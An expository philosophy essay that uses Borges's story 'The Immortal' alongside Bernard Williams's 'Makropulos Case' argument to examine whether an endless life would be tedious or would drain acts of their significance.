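# Borges's "The Immortal" and the argument that endless life would be tedious

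## What happens in "The Immortal"?

"The Immortal" ("El inmortal") is a short story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges (1899–1986) about a Roman officer who drinks from a river and finds that he cannot die. Nobody has ever lived an endless life, so philosophers who ask whether one would be worth having must reason from imagined cases, and they cite Borges's because it is unusually detailed. They often discuss it alongside "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay in which the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless human life would become unliveable.

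"Immortality" can mean two different things. A person with true immortality cannot die, whatever happens to her and whatever she wants. A person with medical immortality does not age or die of disease, but she can still die in a fall, be murdered or kill herself. Medicine could at most provide the second kind. Borges gave his characters the first, though late in the story we learn that the water of a second river, somewhere in the world, can make them mortal again.

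Borges first published the story in February 1947, in the magazine *Los Anales de Buenos Aires*, under the plural title "Los inmortales". Two years later he placed it first in his collection *El Aleph*. *Old, Old Words, Worn Thin*, an essay on the surviving manuscript, describes the manuscript as probably a second draft and apparently the copy sent to the magazine's typesetters, with printer's marks for the illustrations, one of which was by Borges's sister Norah. James E. Irby translated the story into English for Borges's *Labyrinths*, and Andrew Hurley translated it again for Penguin Random House's *Collected Fictions*.

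### The plot

In London in June 1929, Joseph Cartaphilus, an antique dealer from Smyrna, sells a princess the six volumes of Alexander Pope's translation of the *Iliad*. He is a worn, gray man who speaks several languages fluently but badly. In October she hears that he has died at sea and been buried on the Greek island of Ios. In the last volume she finds a manuscript, which makes up the rest of the story apart from a postscript.

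The story's narrator is Marcus Flaminius Rufus, a military tribune in Egypt under the emperor Diocletian, around the year 300. He has seen almost nothing of the recent wars and resents it. One night a wounded horseman reaches his garden in Thebes, looking for a river that, in Irby's English, "cleanses men of death". The horseman says that the City of the Immortals stands on the river's far bank, and he dies before dawn. Rufus sets out to find the city with two hundred soldiers and some hired guides. The guides desert, the soldiers plot to kill him, and he ends up alone in the desert with an arrow wound and no water.

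Rufus wakes with his hands tied, in a stone niche about the size of a grave, on the side of a mountain. Below him runs a dirty stream, with a shining city on the other side. Naked gray men come out of holes in the ground. They eat snakes and do not speak, so Rufus takes them for Troglodytes, a cave-dwelling people he has heard of. He throws himself down the slope and drinks from the stream, without suspecting that it is the river he has been looking for. In the days that follow he begs the Troglodytes to kill him, but they neither kill him nor help him.

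When Rufus can walk, he heads for the City, and one of the Troglodytes follows him. He enters through a maze of cellars. The City above is worse than the maze, with dead-end corridors, windows too high to reach, and upside-down staircases. He reflects that a labyrinth is built to confuse people, but he can find no purpose in the City. He decides that gods built it and that they were mad.

The Troglodyte is still there when Rufus comes out, drawing signs in the sand and rubbing them away. Rufus calls him Argos, after the old dog in the *Odyssey*, and spends what seem to be years trying to teach him the name. One morning it rains, and the whole tribe runs out into it. Argos weeps and says in halting Greek that Argos was Ulysses's dog. Rufus asks how much of the *Odyssey* he knows. The man replies that he knows very little, and that it must be eleven hundred years since he invented it.

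The Troglodyte is Homer, the Troglodytes are the Immortals, and the dirty stream is the river. Homer explains that the Immortals once had a splendid city, which they pulled down about nine centuries before Rufus arrived. On his advice, they used the rubble to build the senseless one. By then they had concluded that every undertaking was pointless. They forgot the new city and moved into the caves to think.

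Rufus stays with them for six centuries or more. Then, around the tenth century, the Immortals arrive at a piece of reasoning. Everything in the world has its counterweight; one river gives immortality; therefore some other river must take it away. The number of rivers is finite, so a traveller who never dies will sooner or later have drunk from all of them. They scatter across the earth to look. (The step about the traveller is reasonable enough. Only their belief in a universal balance gives them any ground for thinking the second river exists.)

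Rufus covers the next thousand years in a few lines. He fights at Stamford Bridge in 1066 but cannot remember on which side. He copies out the voyages of Sinbad near Cairo, plays chess in a Samarkand jail, and subscribes to Pope's *Iliad* in Aberdeen in 1714. On 4 October 1921 his ship stops on the Eritrean coast. He tastes the water of a spring outside the town, and as he climbs back up the bank a thorn tears his hand and it hurts. He watches a drop of blood form, "incredulous, speechless and happy", and that night he sleeps until dawn. He is the antique dealer who dies eight years later.

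### How the Immortals live

The Immortals need only a few hours of sleep a month, a little water and a scrap of meat. Rufus remembers one he never saw standing, who had a bird's nest on his chest. Another fell into the deepest of the old quarries, and the others did not throw him a rope for seventy years. After centuries together, Rufus and Homer part at the gates of Tangier, and Rufus thinks they did not say goodbye. He reasons that in infinite time everything happens to everyone, so no act counts for much.

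Immortality protected the man in the quarry from injury and death, but he still burned with thirst for those seventy years, which makes his neighbours' conduct much worse than absent-mindedness. Irby's translation softens this slightly. In it, the Immortals attain perfect tolerance and almost perfect "indifference", but Borges's word in *El Aleph* is *desdén*, disdain.

Rufus never complains of boredom. "There is no pleasure more complex than that of thought," he writes, and he objects to anyone calling the Immortals ascetics, since they had given themselves up to that pleasure. They can still feel physical pleasure too, though Rufus says this is rare. Rain sends them into ecstasy, and Homer weeps at it after more than a thousand years. Rufus himself remembers reading Pope's *Iliad* with delight when he was about 1,400 years old.

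They also still do things together. Although they have judged all undertakings vain, they agree on a search that will take them over the whole world. A thousand years later, Rufus is still drinking from unfamiliar springs, though he admits that by then he does so out of habit.

It is not entirely clear why they want to find the river. Rufus presents the search as a minor corollary of their theory of counterweights, and he does not mention despair. The best evidence that he wanted death back is his happiness at the drop of blood. But he keeps repeating to himself that he is mortal again and like all other men, so he may have missed belonging with the rest of humanity as much as he had missed being able to die.

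### The story as a story about authors

Many literary critics read "The Immortal" as a story about writing and the loss of personal identity. Their evidence is mostly in the last pages. A year after finishing his account, the narrator rereads it, senses something false, and realizes that he has mixed up the lives of two men. The supposed Roman used Homer's epithet for Thebes and his name for the Nile, "Egypt". The Greek words he spoke when he drank from the river come from the catalogue of ships in the *Iliad*. He concludes that he has been Homer and that soon, when he dies, he will be "No One, like Ulysses".

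A postscript dated 1950 reports that a scholar named Nahum Cordovero found phrases in the manuscript taken from Pliny, Thomas De Quincey, Descartes and Bernard Shaw, and declared the whole thing apocryphal. (Cordovero's treatise is also invented. The Borges Center's index to Borges's references lists it as a "supposed work".) The writer of the postscript disagrees, arguing that after so many centuries, other people's words were all Cartaphilus had left.

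The dealer's name is part of the same design. Jullien (1995), in *Biography of an Immortal*, notes that the earliest written versions of the Wandering Jew legend call him Joseph Cartaphilus, a doorkeeper of Pontius Pilate who was punished for insulting Jesus by having to walk the earth until the end of time. Borges kept the wanderer but left out the punishment. Jullien reads the story as an allegory in which a man who becomes an author gives up his individuality, because what he writes consists of what others wrote before him. Homer suits the part because scholars had long doubted that any single person stood behind the name, and Jullien takes the scribbling in the sand as a sly reference to their quarrel over whether Homer could write. Cartaphilus is also buried on Ios, where ancient tradition places Homer's grave. Girbal (2021), in *Mímesis y tiempo en "El inmortal" de Jorge Luis Borges*,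 likewise treats the story as a rewriting of the Western canon. Borges returned to the theme in *Borges and I* (1962), a one-page sketch that Irby also translated, whose speaker is gradually giving himself over to the famous writer of the same name and ends unsure which of the two wrote the page.

Sagastume (2011), in *"El inmortal" de Jorge Luis Borges*, reads the story as mainly about the self in general. Readers can never quite establish who is speaking, and Sagastume traces this to a view Borges had held since youth. In an early essay, Borges argued that there is no whole, continuous self and that memory cannot supply one, because most of what we live through leaves no lasting trace. An immortal with an ordinary memory is therefore no better placed than anyone else to say who he is. Sagastume also mentions a rival reading by Abraham Mansbach, who finds in the story the German philosopher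 Martin Heidegger's idea that only the prospect of death makes someone a distinct individual. If Mansbach is right, endless life destroys an individuality that mortals have, but if Sagastume is right, mortals never securely had it, and we can learn little about immortality in particular from the blurring of Rufus into Homer.

All this makes the story awkward to use as a premise. Its general claims about immortal life come from a narrator who does not know which army he fought in or which of two men he is. According to Cordovero, the chapter that describes how the Immortals think contains a theft from Shaw's *Back to Methuselah*, a play about people who live for centuries. An author can also give his characters whatever psychology he likes. Borges had the Immortals leave a man in a quarry for seventy years, but another writer could have had equally deathless people rescue him the same day.

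According to Rufus, the Immortals became hardened against pity because they believed that everything in the world compensates for something else. Endless time may have led them to that belief, but the story cannot show that it would lead everyone there. That would require an argument that doesn't depend on details of the story such as Homer and the bird's nest.

### What Borges said about immortality

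Philosophers have reason to read the story as a serious treatment of death. In the afterword to *El Aleph*, signed 3 May 1949, Borges called it the most carefully worked piece in the book and said its theme was the effect that immortality would have on human beings. He also called it a sketch of an ethics for immortals. The word "ethics" fits, because he spends far more of the story on how the Immortals treat one another, and on what they think their acts are worth, than on whether they enjoy themselves. *Morality in transhumanist immortality* takes up this ethical side, using the story to examine the transhumanist hope that technology might carry people past their biological limits and let them stop dying. It argues that the question "what should I do?" is closely tied to knowing that one's life is finite.

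Borges discussed immortality himself in a 1978 lecture, "Immortality", at the University of Belgrano in Buenos Aires. According to the Borges Center, the lecture appeared in print in 1979 in *Borges, oral*. His preface, excerpted on the book-listing site Margins, describes immortality as a threat or a hope that many generations have dreamed of. Parts of the lecture resemble the story. In a German text on the library service Onleihe (2019), Borges considers the Hindu and Buddhist idea that each life depends on an earlier one, with no first life, and suggests that infinite time must contain every present moment, including the one he was sharing with his audience.

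Borges wanted something else for himself, though. "I believe in immortality, not in the personal but in the cosmic sense," he said, as PEN America's *Time After Time* quotes him in English. He meant that people last in their works, in what they did, and in the memories of others. For example, his mother had told him that he recited English poems in the voice of his father, who had died in 1938. This kind of immortality doesn't require anyone to go on living. It is close to what happens to Cartaphilus in the postscript, where he survives as a patchwork of other men's phrases.

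Six years later he seems to have given up even that. In a 1984 interview with the philosopher Tomás Abraham, excerpted in The Rumpus' *Jorge Luis Borges* (2009), he called death "a hope" and said he wished to be totally forgotten.

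## Why did Bernard Williams think an endless life would be unliveable?

Williams took his title from *The Makropulos Case*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček later made into an opera. Williams calls the heroine EM, the initials of every name she has lived under, beginning with Elina Makropulos. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. One dose lasts three hundred years, and hers is running out. By now she is cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses a second dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. According to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, the opera leaves out the play's debate and makes Elina more sympathetic.

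Williams gives her age as 342, of which she has spent three hundred years at 42. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, report that the philosopher Connie Rosati found 337 in the play. Nothing in the argument turns on the difference. (Williams was 42 himself when he gave the lecture, and he called it an admirable age at which to spend eternity.)

Unlike Borges's Immortals, EM can die in an accident. She has medical immortality at most, and only for as long as she keeps taking the elixir. Williams still thinks her case bears on endless life, because he thinks her trouble comes from having lived too long, and anyone who lives for ever will eventually have lived too long.

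### Why death is usually bad

Williams begins by arguing that death is normally an evil. The Roman poet Lucretius had denied this because a dead person no longer exists and so cannot suffer. Williams replies that death can be bad for someone even if she no longer exists to suffer it. A woman who wants to finish a novel has a reason not to die tomorrow, because if she did, she wouldn't finish it. That reason doesn't depend on her existing afterwards to mind.

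This works only for some desires. She may want pain relief for as long as she is alive and still want her life to end. Death would remove both the pain and the wish for relief, and she would have lost nothing. Williams calls such a desire conditional, because she has it only on the assumption that she will be alive. Her desire to finish the novel is categorical, meaning that it doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can give her a reason to go on living. Williams imagines a man who is considering suicide. A project he cares about can settle whether he should go on living, whereas
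 knowing that he will want food and shelter if he lives can't.

It is a little unclear which desires count as categorical. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, defines them as desires that death can frustrate. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, gives the example of wanting certain injustices put right. But other people might put them right after one's death, and then death would not have frustrated the desire. A desire seems to give someone a reason to stay alive only if it involves her, as the person who does the thing or at least lives to see it.

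While a person still has categorical desires, then, death comes too early. She should therefore want never to die only if those desires last forever, and Williams thinks they must eventually run out.

### The dilemma

Williams sets two conditions on a future that someone could reasonably want for herself. She has to be the person living it, and the life has to fit her present aims in wanting to survive. If she wants to live in order to write novels and watch her children grow up, she gets little from a future in which she is content but cares about neither.

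Suppose a person lives for ever and her character stays much the same. Only certain sorts of things can make sense to someone with that character, and eventually they will all have happened to her. Williams thinks EM had reached this point. She had gathered memories and changed her style to suit the century, but she had always been much the same sort of person.

If her character instead changes without limit, she need never run out of things to do, because new interests keep replacing old ones. But the person alive in ten thousand years may care about nothing that she cares about today. That life would then fail the condition about her present aims, and it may not even be clear that the life is hers.

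Williams held that this applies to every human being, not just to people like EM. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin named this claim, that any immortal human life must become boring, the Necessary Boredom Thesis. It is a very strong claim, because a single possible person who lived for ever without becoming bored would refute it.

### The ways out that Williams considered

An endless life could avoid tedium by being divided into a series of separate lives, each with its own character and no memory of the others. Williams doubts that anyone could look forward to this. Even if the same body continued throughout, and that were enough to make every life the same person's, the later ones would have no connection with anything that person wants now.

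A person might instead live many very different lives and remember them all. Williams names this model after Teiresias, the prophet of Greek myth who had been both a man and a woman. He objects that such a being could not have a character. Teiresias's personality and concerns would change from life to life, so nobody could say what he is like overall or whether the next life suits him. Williams concludes that he would be a phenomenon and no longer a person. That conclusion may be hasty, and Aaron Smuts has defended the model.

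Some philosophers have hoped to spend eternity absorbed in intellectual enquiry, much as Borges's Immortals gave themselves up to thought. Williams grants that enquiry offers endless new perspectives. But a man finds enquiry fulfilling now partly because of how it fits with the rest of him, and we can't assume that he still would if he could do nothing else. If he lost himself in it so completely that this stopped mattering, he could consistently hope only for the thinking to continue, which someone else could do in his place.

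Williams thinks a drug that took away the boredom would not solve the problem, because boredom is not just an unpleasant feeling. He calls it a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of a person's relation to her surroundings. A drug would stop her noticing that poverty but leave the relation as poor as before. Williams says one could keep an immortal man happy at every moment by removing his awareness of other times and other possibilities. Burley quotes the philosopher Christine Overall's remark that an immortal dog could probably go on waking up happily for ever to breakfast and a walk, but on Williams's view a human being could have that kind of contentment only by becoming more like the dog.

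### Would someone with a settled character run out?

Many of Williams's critics think a person could keep her character and still find enough to live for. The philosopher Corliss Lamont, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, denied that repetition has to be monotonous, giving the example that he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

Lamont's example counts against the idea that repetition must eventually bore us. It counts less against Williams than it seems to, because thirst is a conditional desire. Lamont wanted water because he was alive, and wanting water gives few people a reason to stay alive.

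John Martin Fischer makes a better case by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures, which we have no wish to repeat, from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again, but she will probably want to hear music, eat a good meal, have sex or pray again. Fischer argues that repeatable pleasures could give her a reason to live for ever, provided she has enough variety and spaces them out. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine compares this to a farmer rotating crops, an image it borrows from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

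Fischer also describes a deliberately limited life. Someone lives forever in comfort, without ageing, and has good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. Fischer agrees that this life lacks much of what we value, including love, friendship and achievement, but he finds it hard to believe that the person would have *no* reason to prefer living to dying. Williams could reply that she wants next week's dinner only because she expects to be alive then, which would make her desire as conditional as Lamont's thirst. That is surely right for some people and some pleasures. But a person can also want to live so that she can hear more music, and Williams has to show that every desire of that kind would eventually disappear.

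Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add projects that are not about the person's own experiences, such as curing diseases. They suspect that Williams and his followers picture such projects as books in a large but finite library, all of which an immortal could eventually read. But people keep writing books, so by the time an immortal had read every interesting novel now in existence, there would be many more. New diseases keep appearing too. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that the fundamental truths of physics might be finite, in which case an immortal physicist could in principle learn them all, but she could still work on applying them.

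Shelly Kagan, a philosopher who thinks immortality would become tedious, imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years. She finds a problem she has never solved and thinks, "So what?" Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that Kagan seems to treat the value of an activity as a stock of information to extract. Nobody says, after many friendships, that she has got all there is to get out of friends. This is a fair reply about friendship, but the point about the library doesn't answer Kagan, because he allows that there will always be unfamiliar problems and paintings. He denies that they would be new in a way that could still engage the mathematician.

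It is hard to see how either side could settle this. The philosopher Adrian Moore has suggested that it may come down to temperament, and Burley, in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. If temperament does decide the matter, Williams is in more trouble than his critics, since his thesis has to hold for every temperament. Rosati presses this point. Some people find almost everything interesting, she observes, and others are content with very little, so whether a very long life would go stale looks like a contingent matter. (Her examples are people who have kept their curiosity for a normal lifetime, which is weak evidence about a million years.)

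Jeremy Wisnewski concedes more to Williams than the others do. He accepts that an immortal's categorical desires might all run out, but thinks some could revive. In his example, recounted by Burley, a man wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After nearly a million years he succeeds, and with nothing left to want he is bored for several centuries. Then someone invents a new instrument, and his desire returns. Wisnewski's other immortal wants to experience every bodily pleasure. Each time he has tried them all, a new technology gives him more to try, first film, then video and eventually virtual reality.

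Burley finds neither life worth wanting. The musician is competing with mortals, and a million years of practice is such an advantage that he could take little satisfaction in winning. Burley compares him to Gulliver strolling past sprinting Lilliputians. He says the pleasure-seeker sounds like someone with a compulsion, and that the example simply assumes bodily pleasures would not become tedious, which is the point in dispute. The objection about competition is easy to answer, since the musician could want to master instruments without wanting to beat anyone, and Burley grants that mastery can be satisfying for its own sake. It is harder to explain why the musician would stay alive and wait through the centuries between instruments, because if he can die, then on Williams's account he has no reason to.

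Wisnewski's proposal resembles an older one by Hunter Steele. Steele argued that we accept some boredom in a mortal life, as long as there is not too much, so we could accept an endless life that is boring in the same proportion. Burley calls this incoherent, because percentages do not apply to infinite durations, but that charge is too strong. If an immortal is bored every tenth day for ever, the share of her life so far that she has spent bored settles at a tenth. Burley is still right to be wary of the proportion, because it guarantees her very little by itself. An endless life could contain a million years of unbroken boredom and still average out at a tenth.

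### Boredom as alienation

Beglin thinks that pointing to all the worthwhile things in the world misses what Williams meant by boredom. Williams feared that a person might stop being able to care about reading any books, perhaps while still judging them worth reading, not that the world would run out of them. This fits his concession that enquiry offers endless new perspectives, but it fits less easily with his remark that everything that could make sense to EM had already happened to her, which does sound as though her possibilities had run out. Beglin points out that Williams says only that her boredom was "connected with" this fact, not that the fact caused it.

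Beglin uses the film *Her* to explain why living too long would damage someone's ability to care. In the film, a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system, and is crushed when she tells him that she is also in love with 641 other people. He may just be jealous, or he may have seen that their relationship has a much smaller place in her life than in his. An immortal who keeps finding new partners, careers and causes would end up in Samantha's position, but with her commitments spread out over time. Each commitment marks something as central to her life, and only so many things can be central, so eventually her life no longer stands for anything in particular. Because she remembers her earlier commitments, she can't help seeing this, and she becomes alienated from the new ones as well.

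Rosati expected that being able to imagine other possibilities would protect us from boredom, and Beglin's account explains why Williams thought that awareness of them would cause it. On this account, Williams is also closer to Borges than he first appears, because the commitments lose their importance first and the boredom follows. But the comparison with Samantha holds only if the immortal looks at her life as a whole. People who remarry after being widowed do not usually find that the second marriage matters less, although two is far fewer than 641.

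Beglin sees this difficulty and does not defend the Necessary Boredom Thesis. An immortal might care about things for the time being, without needing them to define her whole life. Or she might devote herself forever to something that never ends, such as promoting justice. He thinks this second life would have a drawback, which he also describes in a shorter paper, *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*. The particular people she helped would become something like means to a task she could never finish. And if she had taken up the work because of certain colleagues or a particular cause, it might lose its appeal once they were gone.

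Beglin concludes that we should hesitate to give up our mortality, given the choice. Williams wrote that "Nothing less will do for eternity than something that makes boredom unthinkable." Fischer objected that we ask no such thing of a mortal life. Beglin replies that someone who chooses true immortality and then becomes bored can never get out, so she can reasonably demand more assurance than the rest of us. Gorman also treats boredom as a risk rather than a certainty. This position is more defensible than Williams's, but it only addresses whether to take the risk, and it allows that an endless life could turn out well.

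### Could a person change and still want to go on?

Williams also claimed that if a person's character keeps changing, her later life won't satisfy what she wants now. The obvious reply is that people already change a great deal without losing their reason to go on. Pereira (2020), in *Is Immortality Desirable?*, points out that toddlers have reason to reach adulthood, although their desires will have changed entirely by then. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also doubt that remaining the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. The toddler example shows that a future can be good for someone even if it doesn't serve her present aims. But it fits Williams's argument poorly, because he was asking what an adult could want for herself given the aims she already has, and a toddler can hardly consider that question.

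Adults mostly change bit by bit. A woman of forty may live for her children, her research and the mountains. By seventy she may have given up the research and taken up the piano, but still live for her children and the mountains. If she went on like this for ever, she might keep one or two central desires while everything else changed. That would satisfy Williams's condition about her present aims, but only if those desires could last for ever, as Fischer thinks some can.

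Or perhaps none of her desires would last, but they would overlap from one century to the next. The writer in The Philosophers' Magazine says that he would choose another week of life every week, and that this is equivalent to choosing to live for ever. The two aren't quite equivalent, because the woman could have a good reason to say yes every week without having any reason, at forty, to want the year ten thousand in particular. Williams is right to that extent. But if she always has a reason to want the next week, her life never becomes unliveable, and she isn't bored either, since her interests keep changing. To show that she would end up like EM, Williams needs her character to stay fixed, and he gives no reason why it would have to.

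## Would acts stop mattering if time never ran out?

EM was bored, whereas Borges's Immortals are absorbed in thought but no longer believe that it matters what anyone does. Either condition can occur without the other. A nurse can find important work boring, and people spend contented evenings on puzzles they know are unimportant. So even if Williams was wrong about boredom, endless life might still have the effect Borges described. According to the significance argument, unlimited time would make choices and acts unimportant, whether or not it made them boring.

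Williams does not mention Borges in his essay, but later writers connect the two. In a footnote listing philosophers who think immortality would be boring, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin say that Borges "arguably" makes a similar point. Thomas (2018), in *Mortality and Meaningfulness*, counts Borges, Heidegger and Williams among the writers who think that a life must end to have meaning. Thomas's description fits the story better, but it does not explain why death should be necessary.

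### Rufus's reasons

In the fourth part of *The Immortal* (1949), Rufus explains why the Immortals came to think so little of what they did. He gives three reasons in about a page without separating them.

One reason Rufus gives is that over an infinite time "all things happen to all men". Homer composed the *Odyssey*, but Rufus thinks that with endless time and endlessly varied circumstances, it was bound to be composed at least once. On this view, Homer deserves no special credit.

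Another reason is that good and bad cancel out. Every man deserves every kindness because of his past and future virtues, and every betrayal because of his past and future crimes. Rufus compares this to games of chance, where heads and tails tend to even out. He wonders whether the whole *Poem of the Cid* might balance a single epithet in Virgil's *Eclogues*. He says that on this view "all our acts are just, though also unimportant".

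He also thinks death makes people precious, because any act may be their last. Mortal things have "the value of the irrecoverable and contingent". Whatever an Immortal does, he or someone else has done before and will do again.

Only this last reason is about death. The others are claims about what happens in infinite time, and basic probability theory is enough to test them.

### Does everything happen to everyone?

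Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening to an Immortal in each century, whatever has happened to him before. (The figure is an illustration; Borges gives none.) The chance that it still hasn't happened after 100 centuries is about 37%. After 1,000 centuries the chance is about 0.004%, and it keeps falling towards zero, so Rufus is right about events of this kind.

Now suppose the chance starts at 1% and halves every century. Over all of time, those chances add up to only 2%, so an Immortal who waited for ever would have about a 98% chance of never seeing the event. In general, if the centuries are independent and the event is not certain in any of them, infinite time guarantees it only when the chances add up to infinity.

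Many events are more like the second case. Nobody can fight in the Battle of Stamford Bridge after 1066, however long he lives. A man's chance of composing the *Odyssey* presumably drops once nobody around him speaks Homer's Greek or wants to hear about Troy. Rufus appeals to endless changes of circumstance as well as endless time, but those changes weaken his argument because they can make some events permanently impossible.

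Even where the guarantee holds, Rufus's conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Homer is bound to compose the poem only if, century after century, there is some chance that he will work on it. If he decided not to bother because he was bound to compose it anyway, he wouldn't compose it. A guarantee that something will happen eventually also leaves open when it will happen. The man in the quarry could perhaps count on a rope some day, but it mattered greatly to him whether he waited an hour or seventy years.

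### Do good and bad deeds cancel out?

Rufus is right that the proportions of heads and tails even out, but the expected gap between the number of heads and the number of tails grows. With a fair coin, it is about 8 in 100 tosses (8% of the tosses) and about 800 in a million (0.08%).

The proportions even out because later tosses far outnumber the early ones, and no toss makes up for a previous one. After ten heads in a row, the next toss is still as likely to be heads as tails. So coin tosses don't support Rufus's belief in counterweights. If they are a good model of human conduct, a betrayal doesn't make a later kindness more likely.

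He could retreat to the weaker claim that an Immortal's good and bad acts will balance again and again. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads and tails will keep drawing level, although the average wait between ties is infinite. But this is true only of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads will eventually take a lead that it never loses. People's characters are surely not as neutral as a fair coin. On this model, if an Immortal were even slightly kinder than he is cruel, his kind acts would eventually outnumber his cruel ones permanently.

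Even if good and bad did cancel exactly, it would not follow that single deeds are unimportant. If a man gives ten pounds to one child and steals ten pounds from another, the sum is zero, but both children have good reason to care what he did. Rufus treats a life, or perhaps the whole world, as an account in which only the final balance counts. He offers no argument for this, and it is hard to think of one that the man in the quarry should accept.

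The reasoning also fails to explain how the Immortals behave. If every man deserves every kindness and every betrayal, that is as good a reason to throw the man the rope at once as to leave him there. Rufus mentions that some Immortals did evil so that good would come of it centuries later. They, at least, must have thought the consequences of their acts mattered.

### Always time for it later

The third reason has had much more influence on philosophers. The American philosopher Todd May opens *Death and immortality* (2009), a chapter of his book *Death*, by retelling Borges's story. In a passage that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, he says he would have liked to be a novelist but had to choose between that and philosophy. An immortal could do one and then the other, which May counts as a real benefit because it would spare us the regret of never having tried. But he thinks relationships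 would become less serious. Children might not need their parents to survive, people could sacrifice less for their friends, and there would always be time to find the same kind of friendship with somebody else. "When there is always time for everything, there is no urgency for anything," he writes, as quoted in The New Atlantis. In *Death*, an essay based on the book, May (2011) calls the situation a dilemma, since death is bad and immortality would be bad too.

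The Austrian psychiatrist Viktor Frankl went further. Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life*, quotes his claim that if we were immortal we could legitimately postpone every action for ever. This is false as it stands. Trisel gives the example of an immortal trapped in a wrecked car, in terrible pain, who needs to be rescued now. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that the pyramids are crumbling, so even an immortal must visit them before they are gone. An immortal father who wants to see his daughter's first steps still has to be there in her first year or so.

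Postponement is easier to defend when the thing postponed would itself last for ever. In *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life*, Gorman (2022) imagines two immortal lovers. One asks the other to commit to being together for the rest of time. The other is willing, but would like to spend two thousand years doing something else first, and points out that they lose nothing by waiting, because they will have infinitely many years together whenever they begin. The first lover complains that the other gives this answer every two thousand years.

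The second lover is right that no single delay reduces the total. But a lover who always delays will never spend any time with the other, so the second lover has a reason to stop delaying at some point, even if the total gives no reason to prefer one date to another. There are also other reasons for choosing a date. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now* (2014) points out that if I am lonely, knowing that I have for ever does not relieve my loneliness now. Gorman also allows that a particular moment, such as a kiss in a certain moonlight, might come only once in eternity.

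Gorman is more persuasive about large choices such as careers. Philosophers often tell undergraduates not to begin a doctorate unless philosophy really means something to them, partly because it would take up 5 to 15% of their lives. An immortal would lose no measurable fraction of her life to a doctorate, and if it went badly, she could look back after a few thousand years and treat it as a minor episode. Gorman says the significance of an immortal's acts would stay "forever malleable", since an immortal could always take a longer view in which those acts mattered less.

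Fischer has suggested that an immortal could think of her life as a series of novels with the same heroine, each with its own ending. Gorman doubts that endings the immortal chose would have the same effect as endings imposed on her, because she could always change her mind. That seems right if the point of an ending is to put her under pressure. But she may not need an ending to judge that a doctorate was worth doing.

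Thomas considers a more mathematical version of the worry. If we measure the significance of a life by dividing what someone achieves by how long she lives, any finite achievement shrinks towards nothing in an endless life. He doubts this is the right measure, and an ordinary case suggests he is right. A doctor who saves a child's life at thirty does not make the rescue less important by living to ninety instead of sixty.

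### Would people run out of important things to do?

Aaron Smuts, who also draws on Borges's story, argues that immortality would make our decisions insignificant and that our motivation would then collapse. He starts with a person whose abilities are fixed, who can complete only a finite number of significant projects but has infinite time. Eventually she will complete them all, and after that she can only fail at things beyond her abilities or do insignificant things. Alphin, in *Singular Immortality*, quotes Smuts as calling this "motivationally devastating". Smuts thinks that only people with heroic perseverance or supernatural powers of self-deception would keep looking for new challenges.

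Smuts argues that giving people unlimited powers would not solve the problem. If their goals conflicted, they would frustrate one another. If they cooperated, they could do anything logically possible, so no particular achievement would matter much.

The weak step in the argument is from fixed abilities to a finite number of projects. Fixed abilities limit how difficult a project can be, but not obviously how many projects there can be. A doctor who never gets better at medicine can still treat new patients as long as there are any. Smuts could reply that treating the ten-millionth patient would no longer be a significant project for her. That may be true if a significant project has to be an achievement that marks a new stage in her life. But the treatment matters as much to that patient as it did to the first, and the doctor can know this.

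Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, argues that getting a paper into a leading philosophy journal could still be an accomplishment for someone with unlimited time to write and resubmit. He says it would still be difficult, perhaps more so with more philosophers competing, and that an immortal could collect an enormous number of rejections. Standards might also rise. He imagines the humiliation of being asked at a conference how a person could live that long and publish only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

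Alphin agrees with Smuts that a whole society of immortals would lose its motivation. But he thinks a single immortal living among mortals might not, because she would keep suffering losses and growing from them, and technology could give her new challenges. This view is worth taking seriously partly because mortals would still need things from her that she could not put off. However, it defends immortality only for as long as most people don't have it.

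Smuts also assumes that motivation depends on significance. Katja Grace replies in *Significance and motivation*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people seem to have endless energy for computer games and idle talk, while they put off serious decisions and important conversations. She suggests that immortality would, if anything, take the pressure off and make people happier and more motivated.

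Grace's observation is a good reason to doubt that unimportant lives would be listless. The Immortals themselves never lost their appetite for thinking. But her observation does not count against the claim that such lives would be unimportant, and it might even support May's argument. People now put off important conversations but eventually have them, often because they know that they or the other person will not always be around. Without that knowledge, they might keep playing games instead of having those conversations.

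Trisel doubts that people need an awareness of death to motivate them, at least for work they care about. Einstein said that a longing to understand nature was the only feeling behind his science, and Nelson Mandela said that he had hoped to serve his people. Neither named awareness of death as a motive. Two exceptional men are a small sample, though, and Trisel himself cites preliminary psychological studies in which reminders of death turned people away from wealth and fame and towards close relationships and helping others. Those studies suggest that thinking about death can improve people's priorities, but they don't show that it is the only thing that can.

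### Virtue without death

In her version of the argument, in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Martha Nussbaum explains why particular values might depend on mortality. Fischer quotes her at length. She argues that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, and that moderation means managing appetites that can make us ill and eventually kill us. Justice and generosity concern the distribution of things people need to live, such as food. In her view, if parents did not have to keep their children alive, or cities their citizens, human relationships would become more "optional" and "playful", like those of Homer's gods.

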